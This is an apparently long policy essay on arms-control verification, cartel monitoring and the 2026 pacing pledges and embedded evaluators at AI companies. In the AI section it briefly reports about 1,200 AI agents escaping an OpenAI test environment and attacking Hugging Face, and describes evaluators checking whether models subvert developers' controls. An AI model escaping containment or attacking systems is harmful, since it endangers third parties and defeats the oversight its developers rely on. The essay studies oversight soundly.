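Diplomats often discussed several limits at once, signed some and dropped the rest, so negotiating records include some proposed limits that inspection budgets leave out. If the cost of verification decides whether restraint lasts, rivals should have signed the limits that were easy to check, and those limits should have survived. Rivals did mostly sign limits they could check, but when treaties later broke down, the expense of checking was seldom the reason.

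### Battleships but not bombers

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but did not agree on any.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each limit could be checked. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could count ships without anyone's permission. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Aircraft factories, however, could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained reserves that would not show up in a count of its barracks. Checking limits on these forces required inspectors. The Allies already had some in Germany, enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French,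 who wanted strict terms, admitted that the system worked.

Britain would not accept such inspectors itself, largely because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown France how poorly equipped it was to do so. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The American worry fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which inspection helps a rival win a conflict. Britain feared alarming a friend, so disclosure can do harm that the model does not include.

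Easy verification was not enough to secure naval limits or make them last. Cruisers were nearly as easy to count as battleships, yet a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them because Britain and the United States wanted different numbers and types. The naval limits eventually ended because Japan resented its smaller quota, not because any state found verification too expensive. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

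### Saddam's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States did not believe Iraq had stopped, and invaded in 2003.

American intelligence had good reason to distrust what it could see from outside Iraq. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 2002 American analysts were relying almost entirely on the assumption that Iraq was still cheating. They knew Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did not trouble them much.

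Full access could have shown inspectors whether Iraq was hiding weapons work, but it might also have helped Saddam's enemies kill him. He lived in palaces big enough to conceal such work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was encouraging coups, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all of Iraq's obstruction took place at sites connected with Saddam's security.

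Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence is better for the claim about inspections than for the claim about war. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into palaces, and they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme when the invasion began four months later. Iraq also had little to gain by cooperating sooner, because in 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. A government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has no reason to accept the risks of disclosure.

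### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. Scientists from both blocs had just concluded that about 180 monitoring posts worldwide could detect most explosions. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and physicists at RAND calculated that a tester could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavity. When seismometers picked up a suspicious tremor, someone would have to visit the site to find out the cause.

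The United States at first wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union suggested three in 1960 and later refused any. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three, along with three automatic seismic stations. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean's own figure was eight to ten. Early in 1963 the Americans came down to seven but would go no lower. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed this would secure the treaty. He felt that the Americans had made a fool of him, and he refused to go higher.

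The difference between three and seven visits a year could have mattered, although a senator who wanted to be sure of catching the Soviets would have rejected both numbers. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 ambiguous tremors a year (an invented figure), and that inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test. They would catch a single secret test 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. They would catch at least one of five tests 28 per cent of the time with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. In the earlier repeated game, deterring a patient government took an annual chance of detection of at least 11 per cent, which for a single test would require six visits.

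The extra visits would have cost very little money, but Soviet leaders regarded inspection as licensed spying, and the two sides had not settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would staff the teams. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete test ban, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve one.

In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. The treaty has no inspections, and it bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory.

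The parties thus banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. This also suited their weapons laboratories, which could keep testing underground. The two superpowers later conducted more than a thousand underground tests, and better seismology did not quickly lead them to a wider ban. A treaty against all nuclear tests, with a global network of sensors and a right to on-site inspection, opened for signature only in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over verification. By then the United States and Russia had both gone years without testing, although no treaty in force required them to stop. Each government's desire to keep testing seems to have mattered at least as much as its ability to detect the other's tests.

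### From satellites to inspectors

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed in SALT I to limit missile launchers, with no inspectors to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to improvements in satellites. But the United States also had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority. By 1972 the two sides were roughly level. Both changes made a deal easier, and their effects are hard to separate with only two negotiations to compare.

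Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the SALT I negotiators limited launchers, and both sides went on fitting more warheads to each missile. A limit that is easy to verify may therefore just shift the race to whatever it leaves unrestricted.

Satellites could not reliably verify the INF treaty, because the missiles were small and their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" of almost any missile-related site. Moscow refused, believing the Americans wanted to study its other weapons. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

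In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for permanent access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet political leaders decided that the armed forces had resisted inspection mainly to cover up waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

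Coe and Vaynman treat this as a test of their theory. The new sensor and the shorter list of sites did reduce the risk to secrets. The Soviet reassessment is weaker evidence, because Soviet leaders badly wanted an agreement and so had a motive to decide that their secrets were safe. The treaty's terms also made violations easier to prove. Once both sides had destroyed all their missiles of the banned types, a single sighting was enough, whereas under a numerical limit an inspector who sees one missile still has to know how many others exist.

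The START treaties developed this kind of narrow inspection further. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, an inspector could choose a deployed missile and ask to see its front end. The host covered the warheads, and the inspector counted the covered objects to check the declared number without seeing the warheads' design. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, and together they completed more than 300.

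The INF treaty failed despite good verification. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and after five years of fruitless complaints the United States left the treaty in 2019. The United States believed it had detected a violation but had no response that would restore compliance, a problem Iklé had raised in 1961.

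### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 allow something closer to a controlled comparison, because many of the same governments negotiated both. Each bans a whole class of weapons, but only the CWC has an inspectorate. Its inspectors watched the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, completed in 2023, and still visit chemical plants.

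With no inspectors to check compliance with the BWC, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing, until it employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat and admitted the truth only in 1992. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the convention. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected a draft of about 200 pages in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

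One explanation is technical. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, made from particular ingredients that a treaty can list. But a state can grow a stock of germs in days from a sample that fits in a pocket, using equipment found in any vaccine factory. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would have to examine many more places more closely, and would be less likely to find anything.

Industry support also differed between the two treaties. American drug companies feared that inspections under the BWC protocol would expose their trade secrets. Chemical companies had helped to design the CWC inspections and had held trial visits. They also wanted the United States to ratify the CWC because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Their association warned that American firms could otherwise lose about $600 million a year in sales. The BWC protocol offered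 drug companies no comparable benefit for accepting inspections.

Politics in Washington also mattered. The new Bush administration disliked multilateral treaties in general, and in 2001 it also abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also had secret projects that would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant capable of making germs, both for defensive research.

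Most of these explanations involve a verification cost, and the US government had officially cited two of them, poor detection and the loss of secrets. The comparison therefore supports the view that verification costs can prevent an agreement on inspection. It also shows that industry's attitude depends partly on what the treaty offers in return.

Inspectors have not made the Chemical Weapons Convention self-enforcing. Any party may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and, according to the convention's investigators, continued to use chemical weapons. In 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights.

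### A treaty that punishes outsiders

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning each country does better by joining and complying because of how the others will respond. His main example of a successful treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

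The Montreal Protocol's trade penalty on non-members grows stronger as more countries join. Suppose, for illustration, that phasing out CFCs costs a country 3, and that staying out costs it 5 in lost trade if every other country is a member and proportionately less if fewer are. The country joins once more than 60 per cent of its trading partners have. Below that share, each country has a reason to wait for the others, as in a stag hunt. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country would be bound by a small, ineffective agreement.

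Trade penalties often fail because they also hurt whoever imposes them. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions was credible because members wanted to impose them anyway, to stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Rich countries also paid the extra costs of poorer ones. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and members hardly ever had to use the restrictions.

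Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which had no effective penalty for staying out or leaving. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Rich countries' emissions are fairly easy to estimate from their fuel use, so checking was feasible, but restraint still failed.

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and in the 2010s the reports turned out to be wrong. All members had reported ending production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. But atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported in 2018 that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, and private investigators found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. Chinese authorities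 cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

Because the gas drifted across borders, scientists could measure it without entering a Chinese factory or learning anything else about it. But the finding came more than five years after emissions began to rise. The ozone layer can tolerate such a delay, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, a cheater overtakes the leader within twelve months. Trade penalties would also deter less if a government expected cheating to give it a decisive lead.

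### Did the treaties change what states did?

Most states comply with most of their treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this may be because states mostly promise things they would have done anyway. Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting.

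In the repeated game, if a stricter limit doubles the gain from cooperation (C − R) from 2 to 4 but quadruples the gain from cheating (T − C) from 2 to 8, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles from 11 to 22 per cent. A government that cannot detect cheating that reliably may settle for the weaker limit. High verification costs would then produce shallow treaties with excellent compliance, and a count of broken agreements would not include the gains lost by forgoing stricter limits.

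Several of the treaties above look shallow by this standard. The 1963 ban stopped only the tests that states could move underground. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons three years before the United States signed the BWC. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia already had fewer deployed warheads and delivery vehicles than the treaty allowed. By contrast, the INF treaty required states to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and the CWC required them to destroy large stockpiles. Both had intrusive inspections, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, though inspection is only half of what they mean by enforcement. The CFC phase-out was also deep, and it used trade penalties instead of inspections.

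Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had made the more optimistic case in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), and Downs and his colleagues were partly answering them. The Chayeses argue that governments negotiate treaties to serve their interests, but that negotiating also changes what they think those interests are. They attribute most broken promises to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or too little time, so they expect openness, persuasion and practical help to work better than punishment, which is expensive and which governments rarely use.

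Some violations fit this account. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for six years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. Donors paid to close the factories, which shut in 2000, but other members of the protocol restricted Russia's CFC exports in the meantime, so both schools can cite the case as evidence.

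The Chayeses' remedies suit states that want to comply but find it difficult. They do not fit the Soviet biological programme, because Moscow understood the convention, had the means to obey it, and hid a huge violation for two decades. Downs and his colleagues were worried about rivals that see a chance to gain a military advantage in secret, and such rivals are also what makes an AI agreement hard.

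### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, with on-site verification (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, 2026). The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia blocked their return in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

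President Putin's explanation resembled Saddam's. Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian bomber bases. He said Western experts had helped with the attacks and that the West now wanted to inspect those same bases. Russia had accepted inspections for years but found them intolerable once it thought someone might use the information against it. Disclosing information under the same procedure can evidently become much riskier when relations between the parties break down.

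Even so, the limits lasted nearly six years without inspectors. The US State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2023, but saw no large breach. Unilateral monitoring and perhaps Russia's lack of interest in more warheads were enough to keep it near the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian business daily Kommersant. Washington wants a new agreement that includes China. *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each.

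In February the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it led to no lasting agreement. By October, Kommersant was reporting that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no negotiations.

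The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration (Reuters, in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). All three countries had already endorsed the same sentence, with Britain and France, in The White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), and Russia suspended New START thirteen months after that statement.

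By the time the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals ended, war had already stopped the inspections and one party no longer wanted a limit that left out a third power. The expense of inspection did not end the treaty. Any two-country agreement on AI could similarly lose its value to both parties if a third country caught up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI in 2026, and none of them limits what either country may build. The table also includes an earlier understanding from 2024.

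| Understanding | What it commits the two governments to | Provision for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Affirming the need for human control over the decision to use them | None |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Setting up a line of communication | None |
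| Military decisions, November 2026 | Keeping humans involved, with nothing in writing | None announced |

The September commitments take up three sentences of an American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The sentences use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's account was looser. It said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must remain under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* That analysis also notes the absence of any verification or enforcement.

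InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that when the two governments announced the incident channel, it had no start date, and they had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that reports an accident reveals something about what its systems can do, so even a telephone line can require sensitive disclosures.

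The November understanding is known mainly from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In remarks reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, so those statements can't settle which he meant. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

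A clearer text would help, but it would not make the promise easy to check. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, The Straits Times). Even with a good definition, a rival could not verify compliance without knowing how commanders use their software in a crisis, and few military secrets are more sensitive. Officers could also follow the rule during an inspection and abandon it in a war.

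War on the Rocks treats the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures need little verification because neither side gains much by misusing them, but they are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information on its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

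The hotline did not slow the nuclear arms race, and nobody in Washington claims that the new channel will slow AI. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Verification costs cannot yet be decisive, because neither government has offered to give up anything that the other would need to check.

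## Agreements between competing firms: cartels and AI companies

Rival firms have made secret restraint agreements for well over a century, and the trials that followed revealed in detail how they checked on one another. Cartel members all profit if they keep prices high or output low, but each can profit more by secretly selling extra at a discount. Cartels are comparable to an AI slowdown only in how the members monitor one another. Most countries forbid cartels because they harm buyers, whereas a slowdown in AI is supposed to protect the public.

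### How a cartel catches a price cut

The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the cost of detecting secret price cuts limits collusion. For Stigler, enforcing a cartel mostly meant detecting these cuts, because rivals who discover a cut will match it, leaving the cutter with little gain. But a seller can hide a discount in a rebate or generous credit terms, and the buyer who gets it has no reason to tell the other sellers.

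Stigler's cartel members therefore watch their customers. Suppose a firm has 100 customers, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying from one year to the next. If a rival secretly lures away ten more than usual, the firm keeps only 80. Chance alone would leave it with 80 or fewer about once in 500 years, so the firm can be fairly sure somebody is cheating. A firm with ten large customers normally keeps nine. If a rival poaches one and the firm keeps eight, it learns little, because chance alone would leave it with eight or fewer about one year in four.

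Cheating is therefore most profitable when buyers are few and large, and barely profitable when they are small, because a seller cannot offer hundreds of shopkeepers a discount without a rival hearing of it. Stigler thought a cartel's ideal customer was a government that opens sealed bids in public, because every member then learns what the others offered.

Firms can also make cheating easier to see. American cane sugar refiners formed the Sugar Institute in the late 1920s. Its Code of Ethics made the refiners' terms of trade uniform, though the Institute never fixed prices or set quotas, according to Genesove and Mullin in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*. A refiner can disguise a discount as free storage or cheap freight, but if all refiners charge the same for storage and freight, only the price itself can differ. At their meetings, the refiners worked out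 whether an odd-looking sale was cheating or a misunderstanding. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, found that some refiners cheated and the others retaliated only mildly. AI companies could take the same first step by agreeing on what counts as a training run and how to measure its size.

The lysine cartel of the early 1990s went further. Its five members, from the United States, Japan and South Korea, made most of the world's lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. They divided the market by tonnage. Each member reported its monthly sales to an executive at the Japanese firm Ajinomoto, and the cartel checked the reports with audits. At the end of the year, a member that had sold more than its share was supposed to buy lysine from one that had sold less. This removed the gain from overselling without a price war. We know this because an executive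 at the American member, Archer Daniels Midland, secretly recorded meetings for the FBI.

### What ends cartels

Levenstein and Suslow (2006) surveyed the evidence on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that cheating or poor monitoring only occasionally breaks them up. New competitors attracted by high prices are a bigger problem, as are market changes that force members to renegotiate their shares. Price wars often start as disputes over those shares. The average cartel in the studies they reviewed lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and others lasted a decade or more.

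Monitoring may still be important despite these findings. About four in five of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow sampled for a later study exchanged sales figures to detect cheating, and a third had agreed on transfers between members. Cheating may rarely end cartels that monitor well because the monitoring deters it. The samples also consist largely of cartels that prosecutors caught, so the best-hidden ones are missing.

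The later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examined what distinguished the cartels that lasted. Those with a compensation scheme, such as the lysine cartel's year-end purchases, were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. The study concludes, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This is hard to reconcile with Green and Porter's model, in which occasional price wars hold a cartel together. But retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble, and a threat that deters cheating is never carried out, so it doesn't appear in the data as a punishment.

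The study also found that cartels were sensitive to changes in how heavily individual firms discounted the future, but not to market interest rates. In the repeated game, too, heavier discounting (a lower δ) makes cheating more tempting. An AI company that is running out of money may care more about its next model than about years of orderly competition.

Entry by outside competitors is the most worrying way for an agreement between AI companies to collapse. When a group of laboratories slows down, those outside the group have time to catch up, even if every member honestly keeps to the agreement.

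### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping the promise and saying it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The cost of verification is a poor explanation for the change, even though no outsider could check the original promise. A company that pauses alone gets S, the payoff from restraining itself while its rivals race, and inspecting Anthropic would not have restrained its rivals.

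According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had pledged by June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The post dismisses this as a promise that nobody would ever have to keep. A conditional promise is sensible in a stag hunt, but it has no effect until somebody can establish that the rivals have slowed down. In July, employees of leading laboratories added pressure with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but they cannot bind their employers.

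That same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive cited the attack when he called for slower AI development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Holland & Knight's legal briefing *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out his three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Laboratories in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, for example on training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, the limits would extend to other countries, with inspections.

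Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of these endorsements included a number that an evaluator could compare with what a company did.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control, three of them inside the company. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check both, and an independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes the company fix any problems found. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally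 binding".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make its successors more capable (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

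| Commitment | Who can check it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause if safeguards lag | Anthropic | Withdrawn in February |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR, which can publish its findings | Six METR staff at work since October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Four outside groups, on agreed topics | Agreements for short pilots in November |
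| White House Accord | Outside auditors and each company's board | OpenAI counts its pilots towards it |
| Anthropic's delay of a training run | Mainly Anthropic | Start moved by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Mainly Anthropic | On trial |

The delay shows how little the public can verify. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. It still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus made the claim more credible than anything in the pledges did, even though it has nothing to do with AI safety.

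The delay was probably a real disadvantage. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

### What the evaluators are allowed to see

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has six people at Anthropic. They have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and its practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

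Few other evaluators have such terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November:

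- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

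Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

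Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired read the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had a quarrel with the company, but the published terms support their reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also supports it, although he otherwise welcomes the pilots. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House Accord but fall well short of what Altman promised. He also notes that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

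That omission matters for restraint because an evaluator who tests whether a model is deceptive does not check whether the company trained it sooner, or with more compute, than an agreement allowed. A company could pass all four assessments while developing models as fast as it liked. METR's assignment at Anthropic is closer to what a pacing agreement would need, because it covers company practices as well as models.

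The disputes have been about secrecy rather than money, since six people and some desks cost very little next to a frontier training run. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and information they regard as crucial intellectual property is often relevant to a model's risks. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between states.

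Rival companies could let the same outsider inspect them both, which rival states have rarely managed. METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in principle it could tell each that the other was keeping to a shared limit, and reveal nothing else. Cartel members who distrusted one another's figures sometimes used a trade association in much the same way. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic currently works in isolation even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture, partly because evaluators may work for other companies. These precautions to protect secrets would have to change before METR could compare the two companies.

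Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators who test only the finished model start too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The same reasoning applies to verifying a slowdown, but a four-month pilot covers only four months of development, and a company that knows when the assessors will leave can plan to return to its earlier pace afterwards. The same problem arises in Dresher's inspection game, where a party that can count the inspections cheats after the last one.

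### What a government can add

A government above the firms can choose the evaluators, decide what they may see, and fund audits through taxes or charges on the industry. Illinois already has a law providing for audits of AI developers. Under the voluntary arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers.

Fines change the game more than inspections alone because they can make complying a company's better choice whatever its rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, if audits catch a cheating company one time in five and the fine is worth 11, the expected fine is 2.2. Cheating on a compliant rival then yields 2.8, less than the 3 from complying. Cheating alongside a cheating rival yields −1.2, less than the 0 from complying.

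A company overseen by a regulator does not need to know what its rival is doing, so only the regulator has to see the evidence. Verification between states, by contrast, has to assure each state about the other's conduct. With four companies, mutual inspection would require twelve arrangements, each exposing one company's secrets to a competitor. A regulator needs four audits and can keep each company's secrets from the others.

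The calculation fails if winning is worth more than a company could ever pay. A laboratory that expected to build superintelligence would have little fear of bankruptcy, so a regulator would also need the power to stop a training run. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for roughly that. According to Mynavi News's summary of his five principles, companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. The government or auditors it approves would test the models, and officials could block training or use. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, meet safety standards that rise with their models' capabilities, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor.

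How much such a wait would slow progress depends on how companies work. If a laboratory trained a new generation every four months and needed each one to begin the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. In practice, researchers would carry on with the older model, so the effect would be smaller. An auditor would have to establish when training finished and, harder still, what staff used the new model for afterwards. Anthropic's trial exempts safety research, and under a voluntary rule the company decides what qualifies.

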